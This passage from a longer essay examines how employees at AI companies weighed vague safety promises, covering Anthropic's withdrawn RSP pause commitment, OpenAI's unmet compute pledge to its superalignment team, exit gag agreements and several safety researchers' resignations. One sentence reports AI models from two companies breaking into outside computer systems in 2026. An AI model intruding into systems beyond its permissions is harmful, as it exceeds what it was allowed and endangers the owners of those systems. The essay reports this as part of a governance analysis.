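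A second critic said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP tied the company's hands. Some had told him at events that Anthropic was ready to pause if it couldn't protect its models from state-backed hackers. He also pointed to an exchange with Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who had dismissed a complaint that the policy didn't make clear when the company would pause. Hubinger replied that he had been describing the text as it stood then, and had not claimed that it would never change. The critic compared this to a website that assures a worried user that its privacy policy forbids sharing private messages, then changes the policy a week later and shares them.

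This is good evidence that some employees described the promise as firm, and they probably said the same to friends who were considering jobs there. But the critic wasn't a candidate, and he had always expected Anthropic to abandon its security commitments. A candidate fully relied on the promise only if they heard it, believed it, and chose Anthropic over another option because of it. Nobody in the discussion named such a candidate.

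The lack of examples is only weak evidence that nobody relied on the promise. Anyone who relied on it would probably now have colleagues, friends and shares at Anthropic, and might not want to say publicly that the company had misled them. The OpenAI employees who described their recruitment in a court filing did so only after leaving.

Anthropic might also have lost staff by keeping the promise. Karnofsky thought that if the company paused alone in the current political climate, it would look deluded and rivals would probably find it easier to recruit. He was arguing for his own policy change, but the idea is plausible, since many researchers want to work on the most capable models. A company that attracted safety-minded recruits by promising to pause could therefore lose other people if it did pause.

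Anthropic could settle much of this with its own hiring records. If the pause commitment mattered, the acceptance rate for safety job offers should have fallen after February 2026 relative to the rate for other engineering jobs. Total application numbers would be a poor measure, because the company was growing quickly and was in a public dispute with the Pentagon around the same time. Zeki's data covers about six months after the change and shows no general collapse in Anthropic's appeal to people leaving DeepMind, but a loss of interest among a few dozen safety specialists could easily be too small to show up in it.

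Outsiders could survey new employees anonymously, asking which offers they had turned down and why, and only then whether they had read the company's safety framework. Asking about the framework first would invite people to exaggerate its importance. Alumni of MATS, a fellowship that trains AI safety researchers, would be a good group to survey. *Where do MATS alumni go?* describes a 2025 survey that recorded where 123 of them worked, although successful alumni were overrepresented among those who chose to respond. Emails that candidates wrote while considering an offer would be better evidence than a survey, because later arguments could not have influenced what they wrote.

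## Why employees accept vague promises

Anthropic's pause commitment is the best-documented case of employees accepting an uncertain promise. The company made the commitment in September 2023 and withdrew it in February 2026, and some of the employees who had vouched for it in between explained themselves publicly.

### What Anthropic promised in 2023

The first RSP sorted models into AI safety levels, each requiring stricter protections than the one below, loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic committed, in bold type, to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build models that it could not yet protect at the required level. It promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It also wrote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, this "does not mean it is acceptable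 for ours to". Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, described the policy as one the company was "unilaterally adopting" and called the pause commitment perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

Anthropic could always revise the policy. The board had to approve any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that can appoint a majority of the board, and the company had to publish the change before it took effect. Anthropic expected most updates to be "incremental". It described only one situation in which it might loosen the rules substantially, an "extreme emergency" such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. A reader in 2023 could reasonably conclude that the revision clause was meant for minor changes.

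The second version, in October 2024, widened the exception. In a footnote to the March 2025 text, Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Its reason was that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it lowered them, it would have to acknowledge how dangerous AI systems had become, including its own, and press the US government to regulate.

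In May 2025, Anthropic still described the RSP as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards. That version also made the next security level easier to reach by no longer requiring it to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic adopted the level the same month. It explained that theft by the few employees capable of it added little to the risks in question.

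### What replaced the promise

Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the demanding requirements are now industry-wide recommendations, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" on its own. For AI that can automate the work of large research teams, for example, it recommends that developers be able to show that even top-tier states could not steal or misuse their models to cause a catastrophe. At that stage, Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious security research projects, keep central logs of its AI development and publish what it finds.

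| | September 2023 (1.0) | March 2025 (2.1) | February 2026 (3.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic would pause | Whenever its models outgrew its safety measures | If a model in training needed stronger security than Anthropic had in place | For the most capable models, if it has a clear lead or its rivals have strong protections |
| What rivals' behaviour changes | Nothing, short of an extreme emergency | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival lacks them | Anthropic adopts the strongest safeguards only if rivals do, or if it is ahead |
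| Main public documents | Test results, where possible | Summaries of reports on capabilities and safeguards | Risk Reports and a non-binding Frontier Safety Roadmap |

GovAI points out that the 2025 policy already depended on rivals, so the main change is the starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors fell short, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and will raise them if competitors raise theirs. Anthropic did not remove any protection already in place.

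Anthropic has revised the text four times since. In April 2026 it added that it "would strongly consider pausing" even where no rule required it to. Later that month it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report. It has also rewritten its definition of automated research twice, and admits that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The 2023 promise was fairly precise about what would trigger a pause but vague about how firmly Anthropic had bound itself. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, wrote that no version of the RSP made clear what a "commitment" was, and that the early ones had ambiguities "you could drive a truck through". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected this and many other reactions to the change in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thinks Anthropic broke important promises, and that admitting it was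 better than breaking them silently.

### What employees had told outsiders

Oliver Habryka, the critic who had heard more than a dozen times that the RSP tied Anthropic's hands, or bound it to the mast like Ulysses, runs LessWrong, the forum where Holden Karnofsky defended the new policy. In a comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Habryka explained that he had been asking because he thought Anthropic had already broken an understanding that it would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. Many employees disputed that, but they told him that the RSP, unlike any vague remarks about the frontier, was an explicit commitment he should hold the company to.

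His written example is the exchange with Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic safety researcher. Someone had complained that the RSP did not make clear when the company "would actually pause". Hubinger answered that the conditions were "very clear", pointed to the bold sentence on the second page and called such criticism "exceedingly lazy". In 2026, Hubinger insisted that he had only been describing the text. He also wrote that he had always expected such policies to work mainly by becoming regulation, which now looked extremely unlikely.

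Hubinger's account of his own words is accurate, and Thomas agrees that Habryka took the quotation out of context. But the person complaining had asked when Anthropic would actually pause, and a full answer would have mentioned that the board could change the conditions. Hubinger was probably sincere. According to Mowshowitz, Hubinger had predicted a substantial chance that the commitments would one day force a pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on whether this would happen, and by April 2026 it had fallen to about 0%.

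Habryka makes an exception for Karnofsky, whom he found clear and consistent about the policy over the years.

### How staff reacted to the change

Thomas says that many employees had access to early discussion of something like the new policy in January 2025, and that even more could see near-final drafts for at least three months before its release. Karnofsky reports a fair amount of debate inside the company over whether the Roadmap would motivate people as strongly without the threat of a pause.

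Thomas felt "something like mourning or grief" for the spirit of the first version, though he considered the new one a substantial improvement. He also thought that he and other employees had made the old promise sound much more ironclad than it was, which showed "pretty poor judgement" and deserved criticism. When an outside researcher asked whether Anthropic had used the promise to recruit safety-minded people, Thomas said the RSP "definitely played some role", though a smaller one than the earlier talk of not pushing the frontier.

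Others at Anthropic were less troubled. Sam Bowman wrote that the company had misjudged how the political environment would develop, "which is sad", but that the new commitments still had "some heft". Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, denied that the company was making "any kind of U-turn". Karnofsky was "affirmatively excited".

All of these people discussed the change under their own names while working for Anthropic, so their statements are a poor guide to what their colleagues thought. An employee who was furious about it had good reason to say so only in private. Still, the explanations from these employees and the company's critics suggest several reasons why staff might tolerate a promise that outsiders consider empty.

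### Staff can see what the company does

Employees can judge Anthropic by more than its policy. The company now shares complete Risk Reports with at least 200 of them, and lightly redacted ones with everyone who has regular clearance. One commenter on Karnofsky's post, apparently an insider, could not recall the company ever withholding important bad news about its models, except for details that might help competitors or attackers. The commenter did recall it withholding at least one piece of reassuring evidence for such reasons. The commenter also thought that if Anthropic ever hid bad news to avoid regulation, "easily a dozen people" would quit and expose it. Someone who believes this has less need for strictly worded promises.

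But insiders can also be overconfident. Habryka, an amateur in computer security, used to tell Anthropic employees that the company could not protect its models from state-backed hackers and would have to change its standards. By his account, nearly all of them dismissed this, and many told him to defer to Jason Clinton, the company's head of security. Karnofsky now writes that he sees no plausible way to achieve such protection in the next two years or so without pausing development or taking a similarly drastic step. Habryka seems to have been right, with far less inside information than the employees who dismissed his claim.

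Most staff can also see a little less than before. Until July 2026, Anthropic promised complete Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance. It said it made the change because some of the information is sensitive and the company has grown.

### They trust particular leaders

Some people trust Anthropic's leaders more than its rules. In an online discussion about the company's governance, one outsider was sceptical of the Long-Term Benefit Trust but still considered Anthropic the best-managed company trying to build AGI, because of what they knew, partly through private connections, about Dario Amodei and the other executives. They also described strong employee loyalty as a major source of Amodei's power.

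Anthropic's leaders have done some things to earn this trust. Mowshowitz credits the company with standing up for its beliefs in its dispute with the Pentagon. In November 2026, nine months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, Amodei announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models. An employee who had trusted him without a written promise could feel vindicated.

For people who think this way, the written promise was never very important. Habryka makes a similar point as a criticism, arguing that the condition that mattered under the old policy was whether the leaders thought pausing was a good idea, because if they didn't, they would change the policy. Leaders can also leave or change. Even a defender of Anthropic's structure in the online discussion, who trusted the current leadership, thought it extremely important to have a legally binding mechanism for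 when new people take over and more money is at stake.

A company that has kept its commitments can also later abandon them. Ruben Bloom, another critic, says that in 2022 employees justified their work to him by saying Anthropic was committed to not pushing the frontier. Later they cited the RSP instead. He has now seen the company abandon both.

### They think a rival would be worse

Kaplan argued that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training models while competitors were "blazing ahead". Karnofsky believes that some companies not far behind the frontier would welcome a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. He also doubts that a pause would alarm governments, because a company may lose the ability to show that a model is safe long before it can convince anyone that the model is dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened its protections because it could no longer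 make a good enough case that the risk of its models helping to make weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky fears that a company that paused on such evidence would seem to be raising a false alarm. He adds that a call for everyone to slow down is more credible from a company that is winning.

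An employee who accepts this can regret the broken promise and still think keeping it would have done harm. Habryka partly agrees. He calls the old RSP "obviously unworkable" and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he still wants people to hold the company accountable for breaking its promise.

Anthropic already knew about competition in 2023, when it wrote that other companies' dangerous models would be no excuse. One commenter compared the pause commitment to nuclear deterrence. A threat to retaliate can prevent an attack only if the other side believes the threatening country would carry it out even when doing so no longer helped. On this view, a promise to pause was useless unless it held in the middle of a race. Another commenter objected to the idea that some companies are cautious by nature, arguing that a careful developer is no longer careful if it speeds up to match a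 careless one.

A company can use the argument about rivals to excuse almost any risk, as long as someone else is taking a bigger one. GovAI agrees that Anthropic has a real collective action problem, and concludes that the company should push harder for strong regulation than it has.

### Rigid rules burden the people who carry them out

Safety-minded employees do much of the work that an RSP creates, and Karnofsky worries that this work takes them away from more important projects. If a rule seems unreasonable to them, they may follow its wording without serving its purpose. The higher safety levels in the old policy seemed to require protection against state-backed attackers. Planning for those levels, he writes, felt like a choice between "Hail Marys" and gradual improvements made in the hope that the requirements wouldn't apply soon.

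Karnofsky also felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked dangerous abilities, or that safeguards would be strong enough. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, its own policy would have required a pause or slowdown that could have badly damaged the company. Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but he believes it will be easier to write honest Risk Reports now that an unwelcome finding doesn't automatically require a pause or slowdown. A sincere company may choose vague text to spare the people who assess risks from this pressure, as well as to avoid the expensive delays described in the worked example. A safety researcher might feel that pressure personally.

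A commenter called aysja thought this pressure was a reason to trust Anthropic less. Aysja argued that if the prospect of pausing tempts a company to understate risks, people should doubt that it can govern itself, and that Anthropic had responded to the pressure by committing to even less. Karnofsky replied that he meant psychological pressure, not orders from executives, and that people everywhere feel pressure not to admit they were wrong. This clarification is fair, but psychological pressure can also distort an assessment, and the financial reasons to release a model remain under the new policy.

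Anthropic also had alternatives to both the old promise and the new flexibility. GovAI suggests that Anthropic could have committed to minimum staffing or spending on its safety goals, or required the board's approval before releasing models above a certain level of capability. Employees could check whether the company kept promises like these, and if it honestly found a danger, the consequences for the company would be much milder than a pause.

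### Different readers hear different promises

Employees can all accept a vague promise because each of them understands it differently. Karnofsky saw this happen with the security standard that Anthropic adopted in 2025. Some people thought it was supposed to stop even technically sophisticated employees with authorised access from stealing a model, while others thought it didn't cover such employees. He considers the first goal unrealistic in the time available. The second was so modest that Anthropic probably met it even without the limits on outgoing data that had taken much of the effort.

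The pause commitment left similar room for disagreement. Thomas had thought for some time that Anthropic was relatively unlikely to pause alone, while employees told Habryka at events that it was ready to. People with such different expectations could work together happily because nothing had yet forced them to find out who was right. The 2025 policy left the interpretation of any unintentionally ambiguous text to the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer.

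Employees who mistake a vague promise for a firm one tolerate its vagueness only in a weak sense, since they don't know it is vague. The vagueness can also mislead people who hear only one interpretation. GovAI faults Anthropic for giving the impression that its pause commitment was binding and failing to correct it. An employee who privately expected the company to revise the promise had little reason to tell a worried friend, especially if colleagues were saying the opposite.

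### Shares make doubt expensive

Employees usually lose their unvested shares if they leave, which gives them a financial reason to stay, and perhaps to believe that staying is right. Suppose an engineer receives $4 million in shares that vest evenly over four years. Resigning after one year would cost $3 million. At a fast-growing company, waiting may not reduce that cost. If the share price had tripled after three years, the quarter of the shares still unvested would also be worth $3 million.

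Employees whose shares have already vested face a different pressure. They often cannot sell freely until the company is listed on a stock market, so much of their wealth depends on how investors will eventually value it. Anthropic's staff were expecting a listing when the company changed its policy. An employee who publicly accused it of breaking its word might have lowered the value of their own and their colleagues' shares.

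Habryka claims that the senior employees who vouched for the RSP are now worth at least tens of millions of dollars, and in many cases billions, though he gives no figures for individuals. Another commenter describes a less selfish motive. Some people at Anthropic have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and the company has matched employees' donations. The commenter suggests, based on a rough estimate from Claude, that these gifts might increase yearly spending on AI safety about tenfold. Employees could therefore tell themselves that protecting the listing also helps AI safety. The commenter isn't sure whether to endorse this reasoning, and admits that anyone who holds shares should worry about bias.

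The money could affect outsiders as well. Karnofsky says impartial reviewers for Risk Reports are hard to find, partly because Anthropic's employees may become major donors to the nonprofits that could review them.

Owning shares is a better explanation for why employees stay than for what they believe. Todor Markov criticised OpenAI in court even though much of his savings was in its equity. A stock market listing could make criticism easier, since people who have sold their shares have less to lose. Anthropic has also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop employees, former employees or job candidates from raising safety concerns in public. Its staff should therefore have less to fear than the departing OpenAI employees who risked losing equity they had earned.

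### The objectors may have gone, or never joined

A company's staff can look tolerant because the least tolerant people have left. There is little sign that this happened on a large scale at Anthropic, where about 7% of staff left in 2025, according to Zeki's figures. Even if all of them had left over safety, the average opinion among the staff would hardly have changed, though the company could have lost a small group of determined objectors.

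Hiring probably has a larger effect. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, says he never had "the faintest, tiniest credence" in the RSP, and people who share his view are unlikely to apply. Anthropic was also growing so fast that, on the same figures, people hired during 2025 would have made up more than 60% of its staff by the end of that year. If growth continued at a similar rate, a large share of today's employees joined after February 2026. They never worked under the old promise and may see no reason to be angry that it is gone.

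But selection doesn't explain why Thomas, Hubinger and other people who had spoken up for the old policy stayed after the company changed it.

### Karnofsky's case for relying on people

Karnofsky thinks critics expect too much of a policy's wording. He once pictured companies competing to write the strongest policies, which would then make them behave better. He now expects companies to adopt fairly loose policies. He thinks some will do good work in the spirit of their policies because they have "truly bought-in employees", and the others will feel pressure to match the work that the public can see.

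He argues that a strict promise to pause distorts plans and assessments at a company where many people sincerely want to reduce risk, and may commit them to a pause that does no good. If a company made the promise only to look good, it has little effect until keeping it would hurt the business, and then the leaders drop it. He concludes that the strict wording isn't worth preserving in either case. He also doubts that anyone understands AI risk well enough to write a policy that would improve a company where nobody values safety.

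Karnofsky's best evidence comes from a report Anthropic wrote in 2025 to explain why its new safeguards met its own standard. When colleagues later discussed loosening a filter or exempting a customer, people often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update. The report didn't forbid anything, but it made careless changes awkward. Karnofsky believes most of the old RSP's influence worked similarly. Everyone knew the leaders had publicly backed a goal, so anyone who endangered it could expect objections and perhaps a poor performance review.

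He therefore prefers ambitious but achievable goals, and says a runner may go faster chasing a personal best than chasing a world record. He also rejects the complaint that Anthropic can revise its policy whenever it likes, since the new version, which he began pushing for in February 2025, took a year of hard work. He still thinks a unilateral pause could be right in some circumstances, which he has described in a private document, but he doesn't trust himself to turn them into a good rule in advance.

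### What remains if the committed employees leave

Karnofsky explains well how a willing company gets safety work done, but the old promise was meant for cases where the company had become unwilling or its staff had talked themselves into taking a terrible risk. Suppose Anthropic's leaders want to release a model in two years despite a high risk of catastrophe. They would have to publish their reasoning, but in most circumstances no rule would require them to stop. The employees who would have objected might have left or changed their minds by then, and those who remained would have no written promise to hold the company to.

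Habryka says that if Anthropic fails to do something it has announced under its new policy, he can no longer accuse anyone there of breaking a commitment, because they would point him to Karnofsky's post. Mowshowitz argues that the only thing enforcing the old promise was that people would be angry if the company broke it. He reads Karnofsky as treating that anger as a further reason not to make such promises.

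Chris Painter of METR, who liked the new emphasis on publishing risks, worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises slowly and no single moment causes alarm. This matters especially for employees, because a fixed threshold gives hundreds of people the same occasion to object. Under a flexible policy, each must decide alone when the company has gone too far and guess whether anyone else agrees.

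The new policy does give staff some concrete commitments. If Anthropic goes ahead with a high-risk model, its Risk Report must compare its safeguards with competitors' and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. Employees would find it hard to ignore a published admission that a model was dangerous, but GovAI doubts that it would provoke the same reaction as openly breaking a promise to pause.

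On balance GovAI still prefers the new policy, because it thinks honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company won't keep. Whether that comparison is right depends on how likely Anthropic was to keep the old promise. Karnofsky does not believe that any frontier developer would stop for long because of such a policy. If he is right, the old wording mostly gave people false comfort. But if there was even a modest chance that embarrassed leaders and angry staff would have made Anthropic honour the old policy, the company gave up a real safeguard. Employees who accepted the change were betting that they and their colleagues would still object when it mattered.

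## Resignations as a penalty for weak or broken promises

An employee who accepts a vague promise can still leave if the outcome disappoints them. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that people who are unhappy with an organisation can either leave, which he called exit, or stay and protest, which he called voice. Exit gives managers a reason to improve but doesn't tell them what to improve. For example, a shop that loses a customer may never find out whether they left because of the prices or the service.

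A resignation therefore punishes a company for a weak or broken promise only if the person leaving cites the promise. Otherwise, the company won't learn that they would have stayed if it had kept its word. The company also has to lose something when they leave, such as expertise that it can't easily replace. Colleagues and job seekers have to hear about the resignation too, because part of the penalty in the worked example came from good candidates going elsewhere.

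It is harder for employees to punish a company for a vague promise than for a broken one. They would have to resign because a policy's wording was too loose to bind the company, possibly before the company had done anything wrong. None of the researchers who left most publicly between 2024 and 2026 seems to have given that reason. The nearest case involves an OpenAI pledge that looked precise but turned out not to be when staff tried to use it.

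### OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its computing power

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company admitted that it had no way of doing this yet, and warned that such systems could lead to human extinction. The team planned to build an AI system that could do safety research about as well as a person and run it on a vast scale, which would take a lot of computing power.

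OpenAI promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". It gives a shorter version of the pledge in the announcement's opening paragraph, and in the next sentence invites researchers and engineers to join. In the closing section, headed "Join us", OpenAI tells successful machine-learning researchers who have never worked on alignment that "this is your time to make the switch".

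OpenAI's 2023 pledge of computing power to its alignment team is the clearest case of a company using a specific safety commitment to recruit. The pledge may still have been sincere, since Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who wrote the announcement, were going to lead the team and needed the computing power themselves. Leike wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

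But the pledge left a lot open. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, drew on six people familiar with the team's work, one of whom said that there were never clear rules for calculating the 20%. Nobody told the team how OpenAI would spread it over the four years. OpenAI disbanded the team after about ten and a half months. By then, as a share of the computing power that the company had secured by July 2023, the team should have received:

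- about 17%, if the pledge meant 20% every year
- about 4%, if it meant 5% a year
- 2% or less, if OpenAI planned to deliver most of it in the fourth year

Readers also disagreed about what the 20% was a share of. Some took it to mean the computing power OpenAI already had, which would become a smaller part of the total as the company bought more chips. Others thought it meant everything the company expected to have over the next four years. OpenAI had also pledged the computing power to the problem and expected many teams to contribute, so it could in principle have counted other teams' work toward the 20%.

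All six of Kahn's sources said the team never received anything close to 20%. It got a much smaller share in a budget that OpenAI revised every quarter. When it asked for extra chips between budgets, OpenAI's leaders routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. The team still published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of chips held back its more ambitious ideas.

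This is strong evidence that the team didn't get what its members had expected. It doesn't prove a breach, since on the loosest reading OpenAI could have delivered almost nothing before July 2026 and still kept its promise. But a company that meant to deliver most of the computing power later would be unlikely to disband the team first. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

In the worked example, vague wording protected a company because its staff often failed to recognise a breach. This team almost certainly noticed the shortage. Job seekers, however, could not see how OpenAI divided its chips, and the public learned of the problem only after the team had gone.

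### The departures of Sutskever and Leike

Sutskever's departure became public in mid-May 2024. He had voted as an OpenAI board member to fire Sam Altman the previous November, then said he deeply regretted it, and he never returned to work after Altman was reinstated. In his farewell message, quoted in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024), he said he was "confident that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe and beneficial" and gave no hint of a broken promise. People could guess at his reasons, but a job seeker who took the message at face value would have found it reassuring.

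Leike's first message was "I resigned." On Friday 17 May he explained that he disagreed with the leadership about the company's "core priorities" and had "reached a breaking point", CNN (2024) reported. He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" and was sometimes "struggling for compute". He didn't mention the 20% figure, but compute was what OpenAI had pledged, and Kahn's article connected his complaint to the pledge four days later.

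Leike's resignation comes closest to a penalty for breaking a specific promise. OpenAI also lost him to a rival, which hired him within weeks. Altman and Greg Brockman replied that they were grateful to Leike and that the company needed to "keep elevating our safety work". They described an approach that put more weight on testing models already in development than on theoretical methods for controlling future ones. OpenAI moved the roughly 25 remaining members of the team to other jobs and set up a committee to advise on safety decisions. There is no sign that Leike's criticism got the researchers their computing power.

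Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team began having trouble getting computing power. Five said getting it became harder after the conflict over Altman in November 2023, while another said the team had struggled from the start. If the five are right, OpenAI's leaders may have meant the pledge and lost interest after Sutskever turned against Altman. If the team struggled from the start, it is harder to believe that whoever controlled the chips ever took the pledge seriously.

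### Daniel Kokotajlo and the loss of safety staff

Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI in 2022 and worked on governance, quit in April 2024, a month before Leike. He posted that he had lost confidence that the company "would behave responsibly around the time of AGI", which is a judgement about its leaders and doesn't depend on any particular promise.

Kokotajlo came closer to citing a broken promise in an August 2024 interview for *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024). He called OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047, a California bill on the most powerful AI models, "a betrayal of the plan that we had as of 2022". Under that plan, companies would study the long-term risks, commit voluntarily to how they would react when a model crossed a dangerous threshold, and offer the results as a template for laws. OpenAI had published such a commitment, its Preparedness Framework, four months before he left.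 His complaint was about the last step, and OpenAI opposed the bill after he had resigned, so its opposition can't explain why he left.

Kokotajlo also estimated that the number of people working on AGI safety at OpenAI fell by almost half within months, from about 30 to about 16. Those who left included John Schulman, one of the company's founders, and Todor Markov, who later called the Charter a smoke screen. SignalFire's retention figures for OpenAI as a whole imply slower turnover. Safety researchers therefore seem to have been leaving unusually fast, although SignalFire's figures measure something different from Kokotajlo's estimate.

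The estimate comes from a critic who had already left and couldn't speak for everyone else's reasons. He suspected the others who left shared his view that OpenAI was close to building AGI and wasn't ready for it. Some may instead have left because the company had disbanded their team. OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record and welcomed "rigorous debate" about the risks.

Kokotajlo said that nobody had organised the departures. He thought it was "just people sort of individually giving up". This made them a weaker penalty for OpenAI than a joint resignation by the same number of people over a named promise would have been, because job seekers could not learn from any single event what had gone wrong.

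### Agreements that made leavers keep quiet

Many people who left OpenAI had a reason to say little. On 17 May 2024, Piper revealed the exit agreements that Markov later described in his court declaration. They banned people from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and from admitting that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, which for many was worth millions of dollars.

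OpenAI also gave departing employees little time to find a lawyer. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Piper's follow-up article, which describes two cases in which the exit documents expired after seven days. After one person refused to sign and sought legal advice, OpenAI stopped warning that it could cancel his shares and told him instead that it could prevent him from selling them.

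Kokotajlo refused to sign. Time put the equity at stake at about $2 million, and he estimated that it made up around 85% of his family's wealth. He expected to lose it but kept it, according to Sizzltek wiki's *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)*. His refusal was a costly signal in Spence's terms. It revealed more than an ordinary resignation would have, because someone with only mild doubts about OpenAI would probably have signed to keep the equity.

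Altman apologised the day after Piper's article appeared. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the clause should never have been in its documents. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that on 23 May the company told former employees it would not cancel their shares, whether or not they had signed. According to Quartz, OpenAI also dropped the clause from its standard exit papers and released former staff from their promises not to criticise the company, except where it had made the same promise to them.

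OpenAI changed course on its exit terms within six days but made no similar correction on its pledge of computing power, which was attacked the same week. One likely reason is that the exit terms were in writing, so once Piper had seen them the company could hardly argue about what they meant. They also threatened the property of every employee, including those with no interest in AI risk, and OpenAI lost very little by dropping them. Handing over a large share of its chips would have been expensive and pleased a much smaller group.

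The agreements also make earlier departures harder to interpret. While they were in force, a safety researcher who left quietly might have had no complaints, or might have kept silent to protect several million dollars. Job seekers couldn't tell which, and this helped OpenAI because the real reasons for a resignation might have put some of them off.

Even after the change, former staff could not say everything. A confidentiality agreement Kokotajlo had signed on joining still bound him. In June 2024 he and other current and former employees went public with their concerns, and Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found the accusations thin. Kokotajlo's one specific complaint was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer suggests that such agreements may explain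 the lack of detail. That is plausible, but not every vague accusation involves a serious breach.

### Two resignations from Anthropic in 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, announced his resignation on 9 February 2026. Fifteen days later, the company published the version of its RSP without the pause commitment. Many employees had been able to read near-final drafts for months, so Sharma may well have known about the change. But his public letter did not blame the RSP. He wrote that the world was in peril from AI, biological weapons and a series of connected crises, and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is for people to let their values guide what they do, including at Anthropic. He planned to turn to writing and perhaps study poetry.

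The letter could be a discreet protest against the new policy, or it could be meant literally. A company can't tell from it which promise to keep, so the letter hardly counts as a penalty for breaking one.

Jacob Coxon's resignation in September drew far more attention. He had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, where he worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The post received more than 115 million views within days, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*.

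Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. The company was preparing to list on the stock market at a valuation of up to about $2 trillion. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he criticised that company too, so he probably wasn't trying to help it.

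He did not accuse Anthropic of breaking a promise. He told Axios that he hadn't seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but that he worried about what it would do later under pressure to race. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) attributes his decision to concern about AI that can improve itself. He also can't have joined because of the pause commitment, which Anthropic had dropped more than two months before he arrived.

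Coxon thought that OpenAI's staff hadn't fully absorbed what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Someone who believes this has little reason to choose one company over the other. Such a resignation may put people off working at any frontier developer, but it gives Anthropic no particular reason to make firmer promises.

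### Hubinger agrees with Coxon and stays

Two senior employees publicly supported Coxon but did not follow him in resigning. Evan Hubinger, who had once defended the clarity of Anthropic's pause commitment, wrote that "Jacob is correct here". He put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He also said Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another of the company's safety teams, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said the companies were carrying on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

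People who agree about the danger can evidently still differ on whether to resign, and Hirschman's theory offers a reason. A customer who dislikes a restaurant can eat elsewhere, but some harms reach people whether or not they belong to the organisation that causes them. A researcher who expects an AI disaster can't escape it by leaving Anthropic, and may hope to make one less likely by staying. Hirschman noticed that this reasoning can keep people in an organisation for too long, because the worse its conduct becomes, the more important it seems to have someone decent inside.

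Hubinger and Marks also showed that Anthropic's staff could say alarming things in public and keep their jobs, at least in the short term. Their posts gave outsiders much of the same information as Coxon's, and the company lost no staff. Coxon's resignation mainly added evidence that he was sincere, since he gave up his shares. Hubinger and Marks also gave some evidence of sincerity by risking their employer's reputation shortly before a stock market listing.

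*'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI did not immediately comment on Coxon's accusations. Days later, Dario Amodei published a 3,800-word essay urging the industry to slow the development of its most advanced systems, and Altman and Elon Musk supported him. The timing suggests that Coxon may have influenced the essay, but Amodei had other reasons to write it. AI models from both companies had broken into outside computer systems that summer, and more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers had already called for ways to slow down.

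### Resignations from Google DeepMind

Alex Turner, a safety researcher, left Google DeepMind in July 2026 over the company's deal with the Pentagon, which he thought lacked safeguards against autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'*, he had spent months urging stronger restrictions, and about 600 Google employees had reportedly opposed the agreement.

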